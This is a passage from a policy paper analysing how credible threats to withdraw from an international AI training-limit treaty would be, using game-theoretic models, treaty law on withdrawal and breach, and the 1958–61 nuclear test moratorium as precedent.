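But if both governments have these payoffs, an honest government should expect its rival to cheat, and its own threat to leave an unmonitored pause is credible. The rival also has good reason to accept monitoring in the early months. At month 6, a monitored pause is worth 1.491 to each country and a race is worth 1.0. At month 24, a monitored pause is worth less than a race to both countries, so a government that wants inspectors would do better to insist on them early.

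### How much the dates depend on the assumptions

Gan presents these dates as the consequences of chosen inputs, not as estimates of how long a treaty would last. Small changes to the inputs shift the dates considerably. Cooperation is possible only until month 10.9 if restarting takes two months, or if compute doubles every three months. If the leader would win 55 per cent of control in a race, cooperation ends at month 10.8, because the follower then gains less by cooperating. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind and learned nothing from the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months. At the baseline cost of monitoring, no agreement with such a follower could begin.

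The main example also fixes the leader's opportunity to cheat at 12 months, although the leader's compute is growing too. When Gan lets that period shrink and assumes that a year's worth of full-speed progress would be decisive, the date falls to month 12.4.

The results depend even more on how dangerous a race is. A race has a 40 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe in the main example and an 80 per cent chance in the AI Futures Project scenario that Gan uses elsewhere in the paper. At 80 per cent, the leader would rather wait than respond to a breakout, so its threat to restart isn't credible and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually lowers this risk, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, but cooperation is then possible only until month 10.4. If the risk is 28 per cent, the threat is credible from the first day, but cooperation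 is worth so little that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

A follower that cheats from the start of the 36-month pause overtakes the frozen leader, but the leader still reaches the top of the scale first, at month 39.6, after its scheduled restart. Cheating is therefore as tempting as Gan assumes only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps for military use. On the other hand, the model's cost of monitoring covers resources but not the fear of spying that made the Soviet Union refuse inspectors. Including that fear or the possibility of false alarms, which the model also excludes, would make agreement harder.

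This working paper has a single author, who used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and who reports checking all the output. A reader can confirm the 6.89-month figure by hand from the payoffs, but the catch-up times depend on the code. The general result, that a growing stock of chips shortens the time to respond, deserves the most confidence because it depends on few of the chosen numbers. It does assume that compute keeps growing, and a treaty that also limited new chips could slow the process.

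In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoners' dilemma, because racing is so dangerous that each state prefers to cooperate if the other will. If successful cheating were worth 2.0 instead of 3.2 in Gan's example, a government would comply without monitoring whenever it thought its rival was more than 44 per cent likely to be complying. A pause might then survive without inspectors, but a loud threat to leave could damage the trust it depends on.

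### Fear of disaster and the will to respond

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how harmful a loss of control over superintelligence must be before a state prefers to pause. In their model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, and pausing carries no such risk. A state that pauses falls behind but can still win. They measure the harm from catastrophe against the value of winning safely, which they set at 1.

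Their formulas show when a threat to leave would be credible. If two states are equally capable, the winner gains everything and there is little uncertainty about the technology, a state prefers to pause alongside its rival once the harm from a catastrophe would exceed about 1.6. It prefers to pause while its rival races only if that harm would exceed about 8.9. Between those values it would match its rival's choice, so its threat to leave if the other cheats is credible. Above 8.9 it would keep pausing alone, so its rival could cheat without fear of a race.

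The range narrows to between about 0.8 and 2.2 when it is more uncertain whether anyone can build superintelligence, because cutting corners then does less to improve a state's chance of winning. A government that is both frightened and unsure of the technology would find it especially hard to make its threat credible. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

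*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite result. In its model, the first country to build advanced AI dominates the other completely, so there is no equivalent of a nuclear second strike. Waiting doesn't make disaster less likely, because the rival goes ahead anyway. The severity of the disaster therefore doesn't affect when a country acts, whereas in a nuclear standoff the prospect of a worse disaster makes a first strike less attractive.

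The disagreement is over whether restraint helps while a rival races. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses while an equal rival races still has about an 18 per cent chance of winning, and the outcome is safe if it wins. A government that believes this may tolerate cheating by its rival, but one that thinks its own restraint changes nothing has no reason to, however much it fears the technology.

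Other recent models also look for conditions in which states would cooperate. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) includes what states earn from AI on the way to AGI and their beliefs about costs and timing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds risks that accumulate as development continues. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) comes closer to modelling exit, because it examines whether states would join an AI treaty and stay in it if a special processor on each chip could prove what the chip had been doing. Aarne and Petrie conclude that agreements could be stable under reasonable assumptions, but the states in their model choose between only two actions, which leaves little room for threats, notice or renegotiation.

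### What an older race model suggests about inspections

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model of an AI race. Several teams compete, and each can raise its chance of finishing first by taking fewer safety precautions. The winner's level of precaution determines the risk of disaster. The model does not include a treaty, so teams cannot comply with one, violate it or withdraw from it.

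Its best-known result is that information can make a race more dangerous. In one version of the model, two teams are as averse to losing as to disaster, and skill matters fairly strongly because the teams' capabilities vary over twice the range that precautions do. By the paper's formulas, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows its own or its rival's capability. It rises to 33 per cent if each knows only its own and to 42 per cent if each knows both, because teams that know a rival is close take fewer precautions to stay ahead. With five teams and no information, it is 60 per cent.

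In Gan's model, by contrast, information makes cooperation possible. That information is about whether a country is keeping its word, while in Armstrong and colleagues' model it is about how capable the teams are. Real inspections could reveal both. Inspectors might confirm that a rival was complying but also find that it was only weeks behind, and the country that sent them might then want to withdraw even though the rival hadn't cheated.

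### Sabotage as an alternative to leaving

A government that discovers cheating could also attack the offending project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to do this whenever a rival makes a bid for dominance, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state might begin with spying and covert tampering, then launch open cyberattacks on cooling or power systems, and finally bomb data centres. They think attackers have the advantage because nobody can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and an underground one could take three to five times as long to build. They dismiss an unverified treaty as "toothless" because each side would fear the other's secret work and continue its own.

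Sabotage would be most useful to governments that fear a race too much to credibly threaten one, because they might still gain a great deal by stopping a rival's project. In Gan's high-risk example, it could give the leader a credible response during the first six months, when the leader otherwise has none.

Adding sabotage to Gan's main example shows when a government would attack rather than leave the agreement. Suppose that a government has discovered cheating. Attacking lowers its payoff by *k* and restores the pause with probability *f*, and if the attack fails, the government can still restart its own development. A restored pause is worth 2.5 and a race 1.0, so attacking first is better when 1.5*f* is greater than *k*. A cyberattack with an even chance of success is worthwhile if it lowers the payoff by less than 0.75. Bombing a nuclear-armed rival could easily lower it by more than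 1.5, in which case even certain success would not justify the attack. Even where sabotage is the better first move, the government still needs the threat to restart in case the attack fails.

Sabotage may also deter cheating less well than the threat of a race. A cheat that faces a race sees its payoff drop to 1.0, while one whose secret project is wrecked returns to the pause and loses only what it spent. If that loss is 0.6, the extra cost of active development in Gan's example, monitors would have to catch at least 54 per cent of cheats in time, even if every attack succeeded, compared with 32 per cent when the punishment is a race. Sabotage therefore requires better detection unless it does lasting damage.

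Sabotage also requires knowing what to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about strikes on data centres that only run consumer services, and argue that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. A government that could credibly threaten sabotage would have little need to threaten withdrawal to get the others to accept inspectors.

It is doubtful that two nuclear powers could believe each other's threats to attack or sabotage AI projects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that the threat alone might make states restrain themselves, and cites sabotage of the nuclear programmes of Nazi Germany, Iran and North Korea. None of those countries had an arsenal comparable to China's or America's. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) questions whether cyberattacks would work and finds it hard to imagine either power going to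 war over activity that looks harmless. But it notes that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and it considers an attack more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that AI projects may become hard to sabotage by covert or digital means. States would then have only missiles left, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable.

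If the threat of sabotage is real, it applies to a government that leaves as well as to one that cheats. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) proposes that the United States reduce the risk of preventive war by making its adversaries more confident that it won't use AI against them. Quitting a training limit and starting a very large run would have the opposite effect. In Gan's main example, the payoff from restarting is only 0.4 higher than the payoff from waiting, so an expected loss from sabotage greater than 0.4 would make the threat to restart not credible.

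## What withdrawal clauses allow and what they cost

In the worked examples, a government that left an agreement could lose reputation or trade, and a larger loss made its threat to leave less credible. The treaty's text helps determine how large that loss is. A government that leaves under a withdrawal clause its partners agreed to has kept its word, so other states have less reason to punish it than if it had stopped complying.

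The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the general rules for leaving a treaty. States may write any exit terms they like into a treaty, and the parties can end it at any time if they all consent. The United States signed the Convention but never ratified it, and lawyers disagree about which of its exit rules also bind non-members as customary law.

If a treaty doesn't mention withdrawal, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties forbids it unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A state that qualifies must give 12 months' notice. Laurence Helfer's *Terminating Treaties* traces this wording to a disagreement among the drafters. In 1963 Humphrey Waldock proposed that states could leave trade treaties and alliances but not disarmament treaties. His colleagues were divided over his lists, so the Convention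 contains neither. A training limit looks more like disarmament than trade, so a government that signed one without an exit clause probably couldn't leave lawfully unless the others agreed.

### What a state must show when it only suspects cheating

Most withdrawal clauses don't require a reason. According to Helfer, a state usually gives notice in a letter of two or three paragraphs, giving the date it will cease to be a party. Arms control treaties often include a stricter supreme-interests clause, which requires the state to decide that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have endangered its highest interests. Many of these treaties also require the state to say what the events were.

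The word "decide" leaves the judgement to the government that wants to withdraw. It could cite an intelligence report, a rival's sudden progress or a refusal to admit inspectors, and it wouldn't have to prove that anyone had cheated. But the events have to concern AI, so a quarrel over tariffs wouldn't count. A government that knowingly signed a treaty without inspections would also struggle to call their absence an extraordinary event, though a partner's refusal to add them might qualify. *Exiting Custom* (Helfer, 2010) includes good faith among the obligations of a state that withdraws. Other governments can also dispute whether a withdrawal was valid, as many still do in North Korea's case.

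Almost any serious worry is enough to justify invoking the clause, so a government that invokes it reveals little about what it knows. Its partners will have to judge its reasons from other evidence.

The law on breach is much more demanding. Article 60 of the Convention defines a material breach as an unauthorised repudiation of the treaty, or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. Secretly training a model above the limit would clearly qualify. If the treaty has only two parties, the other party may terminate or suspend it. If it has more, termination needs the agreement of all the others, but one state may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes everyone's position. Breaching a training limit would probably meet that test, because one large secret run could alter what every other member risks by complying.

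These rules apply only if another party has breached the treaty. The Convention sets no standard of proof, but a government that suspended its obligations over a breach that never happened would itself be breaking the treaty. Refusing to admit inspectors is a breach only if the treaty already requires inspections, so the law on breach does not help a government that wants to add verification to a treaty that lacks it. It can support a threat to leave if others cheat, but only when the government can make a convincing case that they have.

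A government could argue instead that circumstances have changed. Article 62 allows this only if the parties did not foresee the change, if the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and if the change radically transforms their remaining obligations. Finke finds it hard to predict what would qualify but suggests one likely case: a non-member gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have. That argument looks weak. Researchers have already described this danger in print, so negotiators could hardly claim they didn't foresee it. A rival's progress also makes obeying a cap on training more dangerous without changing what the cap requires. Undetected cheating looks like an even weaker argument, since the parties would fear it from the day they signed the treaty.

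A government without proof must therefore rely on the treaty's own withdrawal clause. If that clause is missing or using it would do the government great harm, the government can stay in the treaty, break it openly or cheat in secret.

### Finke's conditions for ending a training limit

Finke examined the exit terms of the main nuclear, biological, naval and environmental agreements and found that none describes when the treaty would have achieved its purpose. The terms mostly deal with a state that wants to leave before then. In a 2026 paper, Finke tries to fill this gap for AI by sorting the conditions for raising or removing a training limit into seven types.

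An agreement might set no condition for ending and last until all its members consent to end it, or it might expire on a fixed date unless they vote to extend it. Members could relax it after enough progress in "preparedness", which covers safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, perhaps as judged by a council of experts. They could also relax it after a period without serious AI incidents, or once a single global AI project has been created. If they couldn't agree on a condition at the start, they could set up an organisation to write one later. The last type of condition lets a member withdraw because of extraordinary events, and it is the only one that a single government can use whenever it chooses.

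Finke grades each type on four criteria: how accurately the condition tracks whether the danger has passed, how easily everyone can verify that it has been met, how much national sovereignty it preserves, and how well similar conditions have worked before.

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
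| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| No condition at all | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Expiry on a set date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Condition written later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

These grades are one researcher's judgement and are not based on a survey or data. Withdrawal for extraordinary events gets a low grade for accuracy, which Finke considers the most important criterion. A government may leave when AI is no safer than before, and the other parties may reject its reasons.

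Finke would include a withdrawal clause anyway. The agreement would run for five years while a new organisation proposed conditions for relaxing it. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Any member could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if there were no capable country outside the agreement.

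### Why four months

The notice period comes from a scenario in which NATO members and China have signed the agreement. A country outside it that had been well behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build the data centre. Finke wants the members to have time to stop being bound by the limit and stay ahead.

The members' time to respond depends on how fast the outsider can build. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, but one developer has completed a frontier data centre in about four. Finke uses the shorter figure. If the members notice the construction on the first day and immediately give four months' notice, they will be free of the limit as the site opens. If they notice two months late, they will still be bound for two months after it opens. Faster building would also make a four-month notice period too long,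 while reliable tracking of chips outside the agreement could give earlier warning and make a longer period safe.

Four months' notice is short for treaties in general but ordinary for arms control treaties. Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, studied a random sample of 142 international agreements and found that 60 per cent had an exit clause. Finke places the proposed notice at the 28th percentile of 86 of these agreements, presumably the ones with exit clauses, so nearly three-quarters of them require longer. According to Helfer, the most common periods are 12 months and six months. Arms control treaties often allow a quicker exit. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, required three months' notice, as does the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days.

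However, the scenario is about an outsider catching up, and a member that cheats may not need to build anything new. As calculated in the first section, a cluster of ten thousand H100s could pass the MIRI draft's limit in a little over a day. A country that already has such a cluster could complete the forbidden training run long before anyone's withdrawal notice expired.

Gan's model of a pause shows how much a notice period could matter. In the main example, cooperation stays possible until month 18.9, when the follower's catch-up time has fallen from 12 months to 6.89. If the government had to give four months' notice before restarting, cooperation would need a catch-up time of at least about 10.9 months, and by Gan's figures would fail at around month 4. With 12 months' notice, the government would have no time to respond even on the first day.

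A government that can prove cheating could avoid some of the notice period by suspending its obligations for material breach. The Vienna Convention would still require it to notify the other parties and wait three months, except in cases of special urgency. In Gan's model, findings of cheating are always true and public, so governments would have a strong claim to urgency. A government that only suspects cheating would lack that claim, so a long notice period weakens its threat the most.

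### What happens during the notice period

A state that has given notice remains a member until its withdrawal takes effect, so it must keep obeying the limit. Helfer points out that even after it leaves, it remains responsible for any breach it committed while it was a member. A government therefore cannot lawfully announce its departure and start a forbidden training run the same day. The notice period also gives the other members time to make an offer, and the departing state may revoke its notice at any time before it takes effect.

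A bluffing government could give notice of withdrawal, wait to see whether its partners accept inspections, and cancel the notice in the last week. The notice itself is therefore fairly weak evidence that the government intends to leave. Its partners would learn more from what it did during the notice period, such as reserving electricity or recalling engineers.

But even a bluff could lead other states to leave. When one party leaves a two-party treaty, the treaty ends for both at the same time. A treaty with many members normally continues for the rest, who stay bound while the departing state trains freely. They can avoid that only by giving notice themselves, and each day they delay keeps them bound a day longer. Since they too could cancel their notice later, they would have good reason to give it immediately. A government that wanted only inspections might then find several of its partners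 preparing to leave.

### Leaving under the MIRI draft

Article XV of the draft by Scher and colleagues gives every member the right to withdraw but removes most of the benefit of doing so. The agreement has no end date. A state may leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and it must give 12 months' notice to the Coalition Technical Body, which would run the inspections. It does not have to describe the events.

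During those 12 months, the departing state must help inspectors establish that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. It must place its advanced chip-making equipment and every chip cluster above the monitoring threshold (sixteen H100s or the equivalent) under control approved by the agreement's Executive Council, or make them permanently unusable. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so a smaller country that left would lose its AI hardware on terms set by the two leading powers.

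Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these measures go beyond anything they readily found in past withdrawal clauses. They want barriers to withdrawal because if one state left to race for superintelligence, others might follow.

A state that withdraws remains exposed to what Article XII calls Protective Actions. If there is credible evidence that a state is developing superintelligence, or imminently intends to, a member could sabotage its project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by military force. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies it must come only after milder measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacker must state publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council reviews each case.

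The draft bases this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which it extends to pre-emptive action. That reading is disputed because Article 51 refers to an armed attack. A former member could also argue that it is no longer bound by Article XII, including the promise not to retaliate. Treaties can keep some obligations in force after a member leaves, and many investment treaties protect existing investments for 10 to 20 years after the treaty ends. But it would be hard to rely on a state's promise not to retaliate for being bombed once that state had left the agreement.

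A threat to withdraw would rarely be credible from a government that intended to follow Article XV. In the earlier example, leaving was worth −5. Suppose the government would also lose its chips, leaving it unable to train anything large, and that this lowers the value of leaving to −15. Staying is worth 10 − 30*p*, so the government would leave only if it put the chance of cheating, *p*, above 83 per cent.

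A major power that had decided to race would have little reason to follow Article XV. It would probably announce its exit and keep the chips, openly defying the agreement rather than withdrawing lawfully. The others would then have to decide whether to attack a nuclear-armed state, and the last section explained why a threat to do so may not be credible. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce, and mention that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme. Article XV would probably do much more to keep a middle-sized country in the agreement than to keep the United States or China in it.

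It could also discourage honest warnings. A government that said it would leave to resume large-scale training would give evidence of what it "imminently intends", which might invite the sabotage it feared. Trager's argument implies that partners should believe such a statement because it is dangerous to make, but a government that really meant to leave might say nothing to avoid that danger.

The draft does offer a quicker way to raise a suspicion. A member that doubts another's compliance can demand an explanation, due within five days, and can then request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The Executive Council must approve the inspection by consensus, so China could veto one requested by the United States. The United States would then have to decide how strongly the veto suggested a violation.

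### Building the barrier into the chips

A chip that stops working is harder for a state to ignore than a clause. Scher and colleagues describe three technical barriers in their notes to Article XV, but the draft doesn't require any of them.

American and Chinese officials could install kill switches in each other's covered clusters, so that either government could permanently shut down the other's. A departing state would then lose its declared chips as soon as its rival used the switch. But a government planning to leave could disable its rival's clusters first, and each side might worry that the other would do so. A government that wanted inspections could also threaten to use its switch instead of threatening to leave.

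Alternatively, manufacturers could fit new chips with locks that need regular approval from several countries. If a country withdrew, the others would stop approving its licences and its chips would shut down. This threat is easier to believe than bombing because nobody has to launch an attack or make a sudden decision. But the locks would cover only new chips, and a state with a large older stock could keep using it until the chips wore out. A licensing country might also withhold approval during an unrelated dispute, which would make other governments wary of depending on it.

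Members could also place their most important clusters in third countries, where the host or the other members could confiscate or destroy them after a withdrawal. That protects the agreement only if the host is willing to act against a great power and strong enough to stop that power from taking its chips back.

These barriers apply only to chips that the other members know about. A hidden cluster would have no kill switch or licence, and it would become more valuable once declared chips could be turned off. The technology isn't ready either. Scher and colleagues warn that present devices probably have security flaws that owners could exploit to evade remote monitoring. Finke hopes that states will develop the ability to halt each other's AI development but assumes that they won't have it.

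### The choice between easy and costly exit

Helfer compares a withdrawal clause to an insurance policy, because it lets a state join a treaty without knowing how it will turn out. If leaving is easy, more states will sign, and they may accept stricter limits than they would if they could never leave. A state that finds the treaty intolerable can also leave openly, when it might otherwise have stayed and cheated. Finke makes a similar point about AI, where governments may change their minds about the risks faster than in other fields. An agreement that leaves them too little freedom is more likely to be broken.

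Easy exit matters even more when nobody can check compliance. A government then accepts a risk it cannot measure, and being able to leave is one of its few protections. The option to leave also gives the government's threats some force. States can use withdrawal itself to bargain, as the United States did when it left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO to press for changes and later rejoined them.

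The argument for making withdrawal difficult is that it helps a treaty last once states have signed it. If a government can withdraw with few consequences, it may do so whenever compliance becomes inconvenient, or threaten to do so to extract concessions. Its partners can foresee this, so they will be reluctant to close data centres or let engineers leave if the treaty might collapse next year. Their reluctance makes collapse more likely.

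Past behaviour gives limited support to either side. Helfer reports 1,546 withdrawals from multilateral agreements registered between 1945 and 2004, but they involved only 191 of 5,416 agreements, so states don't usually leave just because a clause allows it. But few of those agreements required members to give up a technology that might decide military power. Finke argues for omitting the clause where no capable outsider exists, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the controversy over withdrawals from nuclear treaties. However, the naval treaty allowed states to leave without giving a reason after about 14 years, with two years' notice. It is better evidence for a long period of guaranteed membership than for having no exit.

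Suppose a government expects a race to be worth 2, so it fears a race less than the government in the earlier example, and staying in the agreement is again worth 10 − 30*p*. Before joining, it thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that its partner will look trustworthy, with *p* at 0.1, and a 30 per cent chance that evidence will push *p* up to 0.7. Joining is worth 5.5 if it can leave freely, but only 1.6 if it can never leave, in which case it prefers the race. It will join only if the penalty for leaving is less than about 11.7. The government that valued a race at −5 would join even without an exit, so negotiators who set a very high penalty drive away the governments that fear a race least, which are also the ones whose threats to leave are hardest to resist.

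Once it has joined, this government leaves when *p* exceeds (8 + *k*)/30, where *k* is the cost of leaving. Suppose that a cheating partner would usually leave traces that raise *p* to 0.5, while a misunderstanding with an honest partner might raise it to 0.3. If leaving is free, the government leaves in both cases and so abandons an honest partner. If leaving costs 9, it stays in both, and its partner can cheat safely. At any cost between 1 and 7, it leaves only if its partner is cheating.

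This middle range exists only because cheating and honesty produce different evidence. If both raised *p* to 0.4, no exit cost could make the government leave when its partner cheats and stay when its partner is honest. Negotiators can choose a sensible notice period or penalty, but neither makes up for missing information.

Drafters could still write a clause for the government whose real demand is verification. Helfer notes that some treaties allow withdrawal only when a particular event occurs. A training limit could let any member leave easily if inspections had not begun by a certain date. Everyone could see whether they had begun, and nobody would have to prove cheating. Withdrawal for other reasons could remain slow and difficult. Neither Finke's recommendation nor Article XV contains such a clause. The weakness of this approach is that members could admit a few inspectors to meet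 the deadline and then argue for years over what they were allowed to see.

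## When states threatened to leave arms limits

No international agreement has limited AI training, but several governments have threatened to leave limits on weapons. The closest precedent is the pause in nuclear testing that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union kept from November 1958 until September 1961. It had no treaty text, notice period or inspectors. Each government announced separately that it would stop testing, while their diplomats in Geneva tried to negotiate a permanent, verified ban.

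### A test pause without inspections

In the first American offer, made in August 1958, President Eisenhower said that the United States would withhold nuclear tests for a year from the start of the Geneva talks, "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union". The talks opened on 31 October, and the Soviet Union went on testing until 3 November. Eisenhower noted this a few days later in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958). The Soviet tests had broken his condition in the first week of the talks, yet the United States did not test again for almost three years.

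In August 1959 the United States extended its suspension of nuclear tests to the end of the year, and Britain did the same. The Soviet government then promised not to resume testing unless "the Western Powers" did, according to a statement printed in the New Zealand newspaper The Press (*Atom Tests*, 1959). The American magazine Time pointed out that Washington now had to let the suspension continue or accept the bad publicity of testing first. The Soviet pledge was also vague, because "the Western Powers" could include France, an American ally that took no part in the Geneva talks. When France exploded its first bomb in February 1960, Moscow could argue that this released it from the pledge.

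On 29 December 1959, Eisenhower announced that the American suspension of nuclear testing would expire in two days. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower (1959) blamed Soviet experts for refusing to consider seriously how well seismic instruments could detect underground explosions. "We consider ourselves free to resume nuclear weapons testing," he said, but promised to announce any resumption in advance. Weapons research and laboratory experiments would continue.

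This was close to a threat to leave unless the other side accepted verification. Eisenhower wanted a "safeguarded agreement", and he had removed the last formal barrier to testing. But he set no deadline and didn't say what would make him resume testing. The United States conducted no nuclear tests for the next 20 months, under Eisenhower and then John F. Kennedy, although the Soviet Union still hadn't accepted the inspections the Americans wanted.

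The United States had kept the means to resume testing. The day after Eisenhower's statement, an official at the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons tests, drafted a public announcement about its test sites. *Public Announcement of EPG Phase-Down* (Bankhardt, 1959) describes sites in Nevada and at Eniwetok in the Pacific as being on standby. About 400 contract workers would maintain Eniwetok, where much of the equipment was in storage. In Nevada, crews kept digging so that underground tests could begin within a few months of a decision.

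The digging was a costly signal in Fearon's sense, because a government that had given up testing for good wouldn't have paid for it. It could persuade a rival only if the rival heard about it, but officials were reluctant to publicise any of this, and a general's objection had already stopped an announcement about Eniwetok in October.

### Doubts about secret tests

American officials did not know whether the Soviet Union was complying with the nuclear testing moratorium. Instruments could probably detect any explosion in the atmosphere or under water, but not every one underground. In 1961 Kennedy asked a panel led by the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky to examine the technical questions behind a decision to resume testing. *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing*, which the State Department later published, covers American detection methods and the two countries' warheads, with a separate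 supplement on Soviet testing during the moratorium.

The panel could not conclude from the available intelligence whether the Soviet Union was testing in secret. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, wrote on 3 August that he had nothing important to add. The State Department's *Memorandum of Minutes of the 490th Meeting of the National Security Council* shows that Kennedy then asked for a report on his advisers' disagreements about the intelligence. Harold Brown, the Pentagon's head of research, meanwhile wrote that the Defense Department wanted underground tests to resume "as soon as it is politically expedient".

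So the American government stayed in the moratorium for almost three years, even though it couldn't tell whether its rival was cheating. That fits the worked examples above, in which a government stays unless it thinks cheating is fairly likely. But Kennedy may not have reasoned this way, since he also had political reasons not to test first.

### The Soviet decision

Khrushchev seems to have decided to resume nuclear testing before Kennedy did. The American Institute of Physics recounts in *Nuclear Testing & Conscience* that he announced the decision at a Kremlin meeting in July 1961, where only the physicist Andrei Sakharov openly objected. Sakharov implies in *Sakharov: Years in Exile* that they clashed on 10 July.

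On 26 July Khrushchev met John McCloy, Kennedy's adviser on disarmament. According to the Soviet *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961), Khrushchev said that his country was conducting no secret tests, which may well have been true. He told McCloy that weapons designers were pressing him to test, that Western threats over Berlin strengthened their case and that he had resisted "for the time being". He said that whether to resume was "a question of the future". If Sakharov's date is right, Khrushchev had told his scientists 16 days earlier that he had decided to resume testing.

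Khrushchev's remarks still gave McCloy useful information. Khrushchev said that his scientists needed test explosions to develop a proposed 100-megaton bomb. He had told them that the Americans might help them by testing first, and he had told Kennedy in Vienna that the Soviet Union would resume testing if the United States did. McCloy could have concluded that Soviet tests were likely, but also that they depended on what the United States did. McCloy said that he didn't expect countries to resume tests in the atmosphere.

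A secret American intelligence assessment dated 7 September, which appears in the State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961), put the decision in late July, a little later than Sakharov's account implies. The analysts thought preparations at the test sites had been under way for many months. Soviet leaders had probably expected the Americans to resume first and take the blame, and when that began to look unlikely, they had to decide whether to go first themselves. The analysts also thought Soviet leaders wanted to frighten the West into concessions over Berlin.

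The Soviet Union gave almost no public warning. Its news agency, Tass, broadcast the announcement on the evening of 30 August, Washington time, and the first explosion followed on 1 September. American officials had already learned of the announcement through intelligence channels, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The White House replied about two hours after the broadcast.

### How soon the United States followed

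On 5 September 1961, Kennedy ordered underground nuclear tests to resume, saying that he had "no other choice" (Kennedy, 1961, *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*). The first of these tests took place in Nevada on 15 September, two weeks after the first Soviet explosion. By then the United States had announced ten Soviet tests. Tunnelling that had continued during the moratorium probably helped the United States resume testing this quickly.

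Atmospheric tests took much longer. Kennedy announced preparations on 2 November 1961 and approved the tests on 2 March 1962. The first explosion came on 25 April, almost eight months after the Soviet Union had resumed testing and long after it had finished its series of more than 40 tests.

The delay was harmful but bearable. In his March address, which the White House released as *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), Kennedy said that the Soviet tests had not produced nuclear superiority, but he feared that another series might if the West made no progress. He also promised never again to offer "an uninspected moratorium".

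Some people had suggested another pause during which the United States would stay ready to test. Kennedy replied that his government had examined the idea and found it impossible, because laboratories couldn't keep their best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never happen. Any threat that depends on readiness could face the same problem, although a cluster of chips already doing permitted work is easier to keep ready than a team of bomb designers waiting for a test.

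Kennedy's address also contained a clearer threat than Eisenhower's. The United States would begin its tests in late April unless the Soviet Union first signed a fully effective test ban. The threat was credible because everyone could see whether the condition had been met and preparations were already under way. Kennedy carried it out when no treaty came, but the Soviet Union did not agree to the inspections he wanted.

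The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 avoided the dispute by banning roughly those explosions that existing instruments could detect and leaving underground tests legal. McCloy had suggested to Khrushchev in July 1961 that they start with such a ban. The equivalent for AI would be a cap so high that nobody could exceed it without building a data centre too large to hide. While the treaty talks continued, Kennedy was willing to delay some tests, but he ruled out another indefinite moratorium and said that the country was ready to resume at any time (*Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*, 1963). That readiness was presumably easier to maintain after more than a year of testing.

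### What the statements and preparations revealed

Public statements were a poor guide to who would leave. The United States said it was free to test but held back. The Soviet Union pledged in 1959 not to test before the West did, then resumed before either the United States or Britain had. Its leaders could argue that the French tests had already released them from the pledge, as Khrushchev did with McCloy, but few people would have guessed from the pledge that Moscow would act on that argument.

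Preparations were more informative but hard to interpret. The Americans were still digging in Nevada in 1960, but they did not test for more than a year afterwards. Similar evidence from Soviet sites in the spring of 1961 would have been a good warning of the tests that followed. Even after the Soviet Union resumed testing, American analysts called its preparations "contingent", because they had probably begun before the decision to test. Preparations show that a government wants to be able to leave, but its partners also need to know what would make it leave. In the Soviet case, that seems to have been a combination of military pressure, the Berlin crisis and American restraint.

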